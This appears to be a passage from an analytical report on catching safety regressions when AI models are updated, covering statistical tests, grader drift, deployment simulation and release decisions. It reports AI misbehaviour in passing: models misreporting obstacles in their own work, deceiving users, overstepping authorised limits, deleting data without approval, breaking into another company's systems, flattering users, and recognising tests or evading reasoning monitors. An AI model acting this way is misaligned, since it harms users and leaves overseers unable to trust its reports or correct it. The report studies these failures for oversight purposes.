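1. **Run a fixed core on the exact snapshot that users will get.** It should cover refusals, conversations with people in distress, jailbreaks and hidden instructions, plus one quick capability test for each severe risk. At least one test of each kind needs room for scores to move in both directions. A test on which every model scores 0.998 or more can't do this job alone.

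2. **List what changed, and add tests for each item.** In August, the list would have included the new conversational tuning, the effort slider and a new default model for free users. The slider calls for behaviour tests at more than one setting. The new default calls for tests with younger users and a forecast based on free users' conversations.

3. **Begin the severe-risk tests with the one closest to its threshold.** If a decision rule then makes a later test redundant, the developer skips one with a wide margin.

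4. **Repeat a sample on the final weights if training continued after the main tests.** The sample should include refusals, even if the later training had nothing to do with safety.

5. **Write down a reason for every omission.** The developer should start from the full list of tests in the last complete assessment and account for each one. Otherwise, a test can disappear simply because nobody thought about it.

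The written reason for skipping a test can be short. For the virus-shell test, OpenAI could have written: "We did not run this test on August Sol. July Sol scored 0.529, below the threshold of 0.600. Two of the three Critical tests are below threshold, so this result cannot change the rating. We will run it if the rule or the set of tests changes." OpenAI published most of this, but not the last sentence. A similar entry for VulnLMP would have needed the July result, the evidence that the two versions were equally capable, and the date by which OpenAI planned to run the test again.

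## Comparing old and new results

In August 2026, OpenAI compared its updated GPT-5.6 models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they were replacing in ChatGPT. OpenAI described most of the results as comparable, which it defined as "no statistically significant difference". Such a result could mean that the two versions are equally safe or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

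These are the main behaviour scores, each the share of responses that stayed within OpenAI's policies:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult prompts** | | | | |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
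| Hate | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |
| **Long simulated conversations** | | | | |
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

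OpenAI reported significant differences for Sol on gore, sexual content and self-harm in long conversations, all of them declines.

### Why "no significant difference" can hide a decline

A significance test assumes that the two versions have the same pass rate and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is less than 5%, testers usually call the difference significant. On a small safety test, even a large difference can easily come from chance.

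The extremism test probably has only 53 prompts, because every score in that row matches 48, 49 or 50 out of 53. That would mean the August Sol failed two more prompts than the June model. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from about 14 points worse to 6 points better.

OpenAI used an exact McNemar test in May, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). This test counts only the prompts on which the two versions got different results. If the versions are equally safe, each of those prompts is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, and six do so 3.1% of the time. The new version therefore has to fail at least six more prompts than the old one for the decline to be significant at the 5% level, which is a drop of 11 percentage points with 53 prompts. OpenAI doesn't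 name its test for August, but no standard test could detect a much smaller drop with so few prompts.

The August results for users under 18 suggest the same problem. The score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808, yet OpenAI reported no significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. A fall of the same size might not have been significant either.

### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a margin, the largest acceptable decline, and assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much. The new version passes only if the results reject this assumption. In practice, the tester calculates a lower confidence limit for the change in the pass rate and checks that it is above minus the margin.

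Suppose the margin is two percentage points. The intervals below are invented examples:

| Interval for the change, in points | Excludes zero? | Stays above −2? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to +0.7 | No | Yes | Any decline is acceptably small |
| −1.6 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes | The new version is worse, but acceptably so |
| −5.0 to +1.0 | No | No | The test was too small to decide |
| −7.0 to −2.5 | Yes | No | The new version is unacceptably worse |

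A conventional significance test would report no significant difference for both the first and third examples. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) distinguishes them by labelling cases like the third "no difference detected", which, under its definitions, must not be read as equivalence.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how safety scores change when a model runs inside different agent programs. The researchers set an equivalence margin of two points in either direction, the smallest difference they thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision. ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with tool use, had a statistically significant overall effect, but it was within the margin. But when the researchers looked at each benchmark separately, only four of 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence.

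The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to choose one that the new version meets. Setting it in advance is apparently rare. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) checked 16 sources that claimed a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards.

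*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement or a known level of noise instead of a round number. The pass rate also matters, because a two-point drop from 70% raises failures from 30% to 32%, while the same drop from 98% doubles them from 2% to 4%. For severe harms, a developer can add an absolute limit on failures, which *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes for harms that have no sensible price.

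If nobody set a margin, the tester can report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. If OpenAI tested each version on 53 independent extremism prompts, it could have written that the August Sol was probably no more than 12 points worse in that category.

### How many items a test needs

Suppose two versions each pass 95% of a test and the margin is two points. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of approving a version that is two points worse, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of approving one that is equally safe.

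If each version answers n separate items, the number needed follows in three steps:

1. One item's result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The difference between the two pass rates therefore has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n).
2. To keep the chance of a wrong approval to 5%, the observed change has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above −2 points.
3. For an equally safe version to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true change of zero has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher.

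The margin Δ therefore has to equal 2.487 standard errors, which gives

n = 2.487² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ² = 6.18 × 0.095/0.0004 ≈ 1,470 items per version.

The tester can usually manage with fewer by giving both versions the same items. Score each item +1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old version passes and 0 if they get the same result. If the versions are equally safe and disagree on a share q of the items, these scores average zero and have a variance of q. With 4% disagreement,

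n = 2.487² × q/Δ² = 6.18 × 0.04/0.0004 ≈ 620 items.

Pairing helps because the same prompts tend to be hard for both versions. If the two versions' results were independent, they would differ on 9.5% of items, and the formula would give 1,470 again.

The two versions can disagree much more on a harder test, where both fail more often. If they disagreed on 20% of the items, a paired test would need about 3,100 items.

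Some disagreement between old and new results comes from randomness in the answers. If both versions fail a certain prompt 10% of the time, single answers from each will disagree 18% of the time. Repeating the prompt shows whether the failure rate has changed. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) used this approach to compare two pairs of small models, giving each model the same 2,000 questions ten times.

These sample sizes also assume that the new version is no worse than the old one. If it is really one point worse, which is still within the margin, the test needs about 6,400 separate items to give it an 80% chance of passing.

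Saving the old version's result on every item reduces the number of new evaluations a paired test needs. In an example from *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026), a developer that can run 256 new evaluations gets 256 pairs by reusing saved results, but only 128 if it has to run both versions. The saved results are usable only if the prompts, settings and grader are still the same.

### The decline on self-harm

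In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the score fell from 0.967 for the June model to 0.901 for the August Sol, so the failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the decline significant but didn't publish the number of messages or conversations.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the sample size. With an assumed 200 independent messages per version and an average pass rate of 0.934, the standard error is √(2 × 0.934 × 0.066/200) = 0.0248. The decline of 0.066 is then about 2.7 standard errors, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With an assumed 100 messages per version, the decline is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance.

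Messages in the same conversation are not independent, because a model that misjudges a user's distress in one reply may well do so again in the next. The effective sample size is roughly N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of messages, m is the number in each conversation and ρ is the correlation between messages within a conversation. For example, 1,000 messages from 100 conversations, with a correlation of 0.3, provide about as much evidence as 270 independent messages. A tester can avoid overstating the evidence by treating each conversation as a single item.

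OpenAI also tested the new model with live users and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. Both results could be right, because the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, and a decline on such cases could barely show up in ordinary use, where they are rare. But OpenAI didn't publish rates from the live trial, so readers can't tell how small an increase it could have detected. The company promised to investigate the discrepancy, as it had done with GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

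### Zero failures and false alarms

A model can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. Two versions could both get perfect scores on such a test even if one fails 100 times as often as the other.

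OpenAI added a warning of this kind to its results for GPT-6 Astra. The company had given models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but illegitimate way to get the answer. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. This is strong evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on that test, but much weaker evidence that Astra would never do this elsewhere.

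Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed in any of 20 independent categories, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring a significance level of 0.25% in each category would reduce this to about 5%, but it would also make real declines easier to miss. It is usually better to repeat any test that shows a significant decline, using new prompts.

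Non-inferiority tests have a similar problem. If a new version has to pass 20 independent tests, each with 80% power, a version that is as safe as the old one will pass all of them only about 1% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 80% would require about 1,550 items for each paired test in the earlier example, instead of 620. A developer with a limited budget therefore has to decide which categories need a strict test.

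### Which old version to compare with

On sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.991 in May and 0.939 in June, and the August Sol scored 0.922. OpenAI compared the August score with the June score, which was 1.7 points higher. From May to August, the score fell 6.9 points and the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 7.8%. If each version were tested on 115 independent prompts, z would be 0.5 for the comparison with June and 2.6 for the comparison with May.

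Comparing the release with June was a reasonable way to judge how it would affect users, because June was the version they already had. But small losses can add up, just as small gains in capability can. If a developer lets each update lose up to two percentage points, five updates could lower the pass rate from 95% to 85%, tripling the failure rate.

A fixed early baseline prevents this. Google does something similar for capabilities by comparing new versions with the last fully assessed one. The developer could require each new version to be no more than two points worse than the previous one and no more than three points worse than a chosen early version. If the first two updates each lost two points, the second would fail.

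The developer should choose the baseline in advance, because the choice can change the conclusion. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.829 on the same test, so the August Sol was a clear improvement on that version. Always using the best past score would be unfair to the new version, since the highest of several noisy results is usually partly luck. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* describes a related effect that occurs when a developer selects a model because it did well on a test and then reuses that test to judge the next version. The old model's lucky score makes an improvement harder to prove. Running both versions on new prompts removes the old model's advantage.

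### When the test or the grader changes

OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. The scores it published for the same two models in May and August show how much this matters:

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant: May → August | GPT-5.5 Instant: May → August |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, long conversations | 0.924 → 0.816 | 0.913 → 0.839 |
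| Self-harm, images | 0.993 → 0.871 | 0.982 → 0.868 |
| Hate | 0.904 → 1.000 | 0.827 → 1.000 |

Both models' scores moved in the same direction on each test, so the cause was probably a change in the tests or graders. On self-harm conversations, the August Sol scored 0.901, which was 0.062 higher than GPT-5.5 Instant's score of 0.839 when measured in August. Comparing Sol's score with the 0.913 that GPT-5.5 Instant got in May would wrongly suggest a slight decline.

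Re-measuring the old model is the right approach, but OpenAI uses the latest version of each old model, which may not be the one it tested at launch. A developer can separate the effect of the update from the effect of a new test by keeping the old snapshot and running both models on both the old and new tests. It can then measure the update's effect by comparing the two models on the same test, and the new test's effect by comparing the same model's results on both tests.

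AI graders need the same care. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how severely AI models marked essays and found a significant shift in all five version changes it examined. Even within a model family, marking became harsher after some changes and more lenient after others. The study used a hosted service whose model aliases could change, so some of the shifts may have come from the service and not the models.

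A developer can't reliably correct for a new grader by adding or subtracting a fixed amount from its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The new Mistral model was more lenient on average, but the bigger change was that it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Adjusting the scores to match the old average barely reduced the differences on individual proposals.

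The safest approach is to save both versions' answers and have the same grader mark all of them. Grading saved answers costs much less than running the models again. Zhang and Yang also suggest testing a new grader on about 200 reference cases before relying on it.

Sometimes an apparent regression is a fault in the test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on the hate test, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) attributes apparent declines on two other tests largely to mismatches between graders, and the company decided to drop both tests until it had fixed them.

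These explanations are plausible, but developers have more reason to look for mistakes in bad results than in good ones. A grader that wrongly passed the new version's answers could easily go unnoticed. Human reviewers can reduce this bias by checking a sample of both passes and failures without knowing which version wrote each answer.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when recent models score so highly that it can no longer show improvement. OpenAI dropped its two older tests of hidden instructions from the GPT-6 Astra card for this reason and relied on attacks by GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of the hidden instructions that GPT-Red wrote, compared with 96.23% before. Near the top of the scale, failure rates show changes more clearly than pass rates. Here the pass rate rose by 3.6 points, while the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about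 an eighteenth of what it had been.

A developer who replaces a saturated test can no longer compare new results directly with earlier ones. The developer can keep some of the comparison by continuing to run a small sample of the old test, which would still detect a sudden collapse in performance.

### Simulating real use

Models can often recognise safety tests, which can distort comparisons. If a new version is better at recognising tests and behaves more carefully when it does, its scores will improve even if its behaviour with real users doesn't. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or tests. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real conversations.

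Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, avoid most of this problem with a method called deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use AI graders to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count known ones.
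4. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones.

The researchers evaluated the simulation method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases. For types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six cases those tests missed involved extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the tests therefore showed no change. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16, a much smaller difference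 in accuracy.

This matters for the August comparison because its main scores come from the same kind of difficult prompts. A decline on those prompts warrants a closer look but doesn't reliably predict what most users will see.

Deployment simulation is not yet a reliable forecast either. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, though it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

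OpenAI used the method in July to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. It simulated both models, so that flaws in the simulation would affect them similarly. To find changes that were unlikely to be noise, it used a two-sided Fisher exact test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split of violations would be if both models had the same rate. Only two kinds of forbidden content changed significantly. Violations involving sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

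Each model needs about 80,000 replies for a difference between 0.05% and 0.07% to be significant, even at the lenient 10% level that OpenAI chose. OpenAI also did not correct for testing several categories. Williams and colleagues tracked 11 types of forbidden content for GPT-5.4. Testing 11 categories at the 10% level produces about one false alarm on average, so one of the two changes could be due to chance.

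OpenAI reported a median error of 1.2-fold for these categories. To calculate it, the company had GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in its own past conversations and compared the simulated violation rates with the real ones. A simulated rate of 12 per 100,000 and a real rate of 10 would be a 1.2-fold error. The figure therefore measures how realistic the simulation was for GPT-5.5, not how accurate the forecast for Sol was. The median error was 1.5-fold for deception and similar misbehaviour. OpenAI couldn't properly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

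The company also simulated coding work by its own employees. GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In September, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol. Because Sol did worse than GPT-5.5, that comparison alone doesn't show whether Astra is better than GPT-5.5.

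Simulation is also unlikely to find very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations may never trigger a problem that depends on a new tool. Developers still need deliberately difficult tests for these cases.

Outside researchers can try the method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat are too imprecise to confirm a two-point margin, but they could reveal a large decline that a developer had not reported.

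## Acting when the new version does worse

A developer that finds a regression before release can hold the new version back, retrain it, add safeguards, limit who may use it, or release it anyway and monitor it closely. After release, the developer can also return users to the earlier version. Knowing that there is a regression isn't enough to choose among these options, because the earlier version has faults too, and a delay leaves users with those faults for longer.

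### The choices and what to record

| Choice | What speaks for it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the release | Users keep a version whose faults the developer already knows | The failed tests, the result that would permit release, and whether staff still use the model |
| Retrain | It can remove the fault itself, so safety doesn't depend on a filter | The new snapshot's identifier and its results on all the core tests, including those the old one passed |
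| Add safeguards | It is quick, and it works if a filter can recognise the harm | How much harm the filter stops and how many harmless requests it blocks |
| Restrict access | Vetted users still get the benefits | Who gets access, on what terms, and what would justify opening it up |
| Release with monitoring | The decline may not appear in real use | The rate that would lead to withdrawal, and how soon monitoring could detect it |
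| Return to the earlier version | It quickly ends users' exposure to the fault | The exact snapshot, filters and tools that users now have |

Whatever it chooses, the developer should also record who decided, how large and how certain the decline was, and which testers objected.

Which of these choices will work depends on the fault. A filter can catch graphic sexual content, but it is little help with a model that misreports its own work, because detecting that requires information about what the model did. Restricting access to vetted users would not stop a model from flattering them, but it suits a model that has become more dangerous if misused. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability.

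A hold can also begin during training. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It kept some larger reinforcement learning runs paused for longer and restarted one on 28 August 2026. According to Fortune, OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in.

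### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name and without announcing it beforehand. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally given good results. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

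A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests counted the same kind of ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so more flattery could improve both the training signal and the test result. Training on ratings and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

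By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night, which reduced the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours. Even a few days mattered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to describe their known limitations. It also said it would block a launch over problems in areas such as deception or personality, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

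### The August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Fifteen months later, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it was replacing on gore, sexual content and long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it and dealt with each decline differently. For sexual content, it added a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic material from users, but OpenAI's main behaviour scores don't show how well that safeguard works. For gore, the only extra protection it described was for users it believes may be under 18.

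For self-harm, OpenAI's reason was that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

This is better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-4o because it concerns bad responses, not just whether users were pleased. Results from real use also deserve some weight when they conflict with results from a deliberately difficult test, because Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's difficult prompts predicted changes in real use poorly.

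But OpenAI didn't publish the size of the experiments or the rates it saw, and an experiment like this can easily miss the problem. Suppose the old version gives 10 bad replies about self-harm in every 100,000, and the new version gives 30. Testing about 80,000 replies from each version, which is not many for ChatGPT, would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Now suppose the rate triples only in long conversations, and that these account for a tenth of the old version's bad replies. The overall rate then rises only from 10 to 12, and the same chance of detecting the change takes about 4.3 million replies from each version. OpenAI could have run a much smaller check by looking only at long conversations with people in distress.

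The explanation also mentions only Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, did almost as badly on the self-harm conversations, and OpenAI did not comment on that result.

The release fits poorly with OpenAI's 2025 promise that indirect measurements could block a launch even when user trials looked good, since a simulated conversation is that kind of measurement. OpenAI did keep its promise to disclose known limitations by reporting Sol's decline on the day of release.

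OpenAI's reason was fair, but it published too little to show that the release was safe. It could also have kept the June model for conversations about self-harm and used the update for all others. Anthropic already does something similar, with filters that send some requests from Claude Fable 5 to an older model. OpenAI would have had to test the switch between models, because a sudden change of tone could upset someone in the middle of a conversation about self-harm.

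### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown a high level of deception and would go beyond what someone had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within authorised limits and the other about reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

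These two faults are worse together because a user can undo an unauthorised change that the agent reports, but may not find out about one it leaves out. Users already had GPT-6 Astra, so the hold only kept them from getting an improvement. OpenAI held back one model of the new generation but still released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

A model withheld from the public can still do harm if employees use it. OpenAI requires each Astra model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and monitors everything the model does during that use, including its written reasoning.

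GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In the system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly in agent work. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on what they had done, a problem OpenAI covered in a separate section called "Blocker Deception".

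So the tendency to overstep seems to be back to roughly GPT-6 Astra's level, but honest reporting, which was also a problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, is still worse than in GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release one model and not the other. The decline may have been smaller this time, and the company says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. To judge whether the decision was justified, readers would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests and the standard it failed to meet, but the card's summary of safety results compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra instead.

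GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, since the scores don't show that behaviour in real use got worse. But similar scores are less reassuring when the new model is more aware of being tested.

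Last-minute fixes create another problem, because outside testers may already have finished their work. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that some early testers complained that the models got stuck in loops and gave up on tasks. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, which some reviewers had missed. SecureBio had delivered its final report on the model's biological risks on 13 November, four days before launch. The late changes may have had nothing to do with biology, or even with the model's weights. But a developer that changes a model after outside testing ends should at least repeat the tests that had already found a regression.

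### Going back is also a change

Returning to an old version restores the old weights, but the filters, tools and known attacks have usually moved on since its safety tests.

If OpenAI had to replace GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, users would get a model that is less capable at hacking but much easier to trick into giving forbidden cyber assistance. Attackers have also had months to study Sol. The dots agents, which run unsupervised and read mail from strangers, would depend on a model that OpenAI had not tested in that role when it launched them. Any classifier that OpenAI had trained on Astra's internal state might not work on Sol's.

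Some effects of the faulty version can also outlast it. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse. If a faulty version saved entries to that memory, the restored model may still read them.

Checking the old version is easiest before anything has gone wrong. A developer that compares versions properly is already running the old one on current tests, so it can run a few of them with the new filters and tools switched on and learn at each release whether the old version is still safe to return to. If it hasn't done this and the new version has a serious fault, waiting for a full evaluation would be a mistake. It can move a small share of users back, run the core tests within hours and then move the rest.

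Customers also need to know the date of the switch. In April 2025, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to at least three systems within four days: the earlier version, the update, and the update with an edited system prompt.

### Should a regression always block a release?

The main argument against a strict rule is that delay can also postpone safety improvements. If OpenAI had held back the August update, ChatGPT users would have kept a model that made many more factual errors. On three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones, Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and the score on a test of clinical work rose from 38.4 to 54.0. Tests of the new model don't measure the harm to someone who gets a wrong answer about a drug because the better model is on hold.

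A rule that blocks every update with a statistically significant decline would also block many harmless updates because of false alarms. Worse, a developer could avoid delays by testing less, because small tests rarely show a significant decline.

These are good arguments against automatically blocking every update that does worse, but they don't justify releasing whenever the gains look larger than the losses. Almost every update improves something, so a company under commercial pressure can almost always make that case. The delay may also be short. SecureBio received updated configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra a week after it reported the weak refusals on DNA screening. Longer holds do have drawbacks, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

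A developer can often avoid choosing between releasing and blocking an update by splitting it. OpenAI builds its ChatGPT updates from many small changes that it first tests separately, so it may be able to leave out the change that causes the decline and ship the rest. When that isn't possible, a sensible rule would block releases only for declines in a few severe categories, such as self-harm, deception and help with weapons, and would set the acceptable margin and the size of the test beforehand. A senior person could override the block only by signing a published reason that includes the live rates and the point at which the company would withdraw the model.

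## Safety ratings and scorecards after a model changes

A safety rating reduces many test results to one word or grade, and people keep quoting it long after the tests. It can become outdated when the developer changes the model, attackers find better methods, or the rater changes the scale. OpenAI's risk designations and three prominent outside ratings have no expiry date.

### How a new model gets its designation

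OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used a scorecard with four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each category Low, Medium, High or Critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was Medium or lower. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories, which made it Medium overall.

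If a model is rated with its safeguards in place, weakening a filter could make the rating wrong. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels and began rating capability alone, assessing safeguards separately. A High rating now stays valid when a filter changes, but it doesn't show whether the filters work.

OpenAI compares test results with indicative thresholds and then makes a judgement. In cybersecurity, a High rating means a model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model rated Critical could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

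In August 2026, OpenAI gave the updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna the same designations as the July versions. The evidence behind them varied:

| August designation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Biology: at least High | New tests of both models |
| Biology: below Critical | New tests of Sol, with no published results for Luna |
| Cybersecurity: at least High | New tests of near-final versions |
| Cybersecurity: below Critical | Inherited from the July models |
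| Self-improvement: below High | Inherited from the July models |

An inherited designation is only as reliable as the original rating and the argument that the two models are alike. Inheriting "High" is fairly safe because the developer keeps strong safeguards even if the new model doesn't need them, but inheriting "below High" is riskier because a mistake could leave a dangerous model without adequate protection.

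Developers also apply ratings as a precaution when they can't rule out a danger. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes two cases. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's threshold for helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it required strong safeguards. Meta couldn't rule out that its Muse Spark model would substantially help an attacker make such weapons if released without safeguards, and rated it "high risk". Meta rated the remaining risk with safeguards "moderate or lower", which depends on the filters, as OpenAI's early ratings did.

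A developer that applied a precautionary rating because the evidence was unclear needs clear evidence of safety to remove it, and a slightly lower score on the next version is not enough.

### What outside raters grade

The Future of Life Institute grades companies. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, grades chat systems on a benchmark called AILuminate, which its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families, rates products for children and teenagers, using a method described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

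| Rating | What it names | Date it gives | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's designations | A model, sometimes with a month | Publication of the system card | OpenAI decides at each release |
| AI Safety Index | A company, with one flagship model for part of the evidence | Cut-off for evidence | The next edition, about six months later |
| AILuminate | A fixed system, a language and a benchmark version | When the person quoting the grade looked it up | The changed system counts as a different one |
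| Common Sense Media | A product, such as ChatGPT | Publication or update of the review | No stated rule |

### The AI Safety Index

The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts gave OpenAI a C, and OpenAI's column listed GPT-5.5 as the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the grade covers neither.

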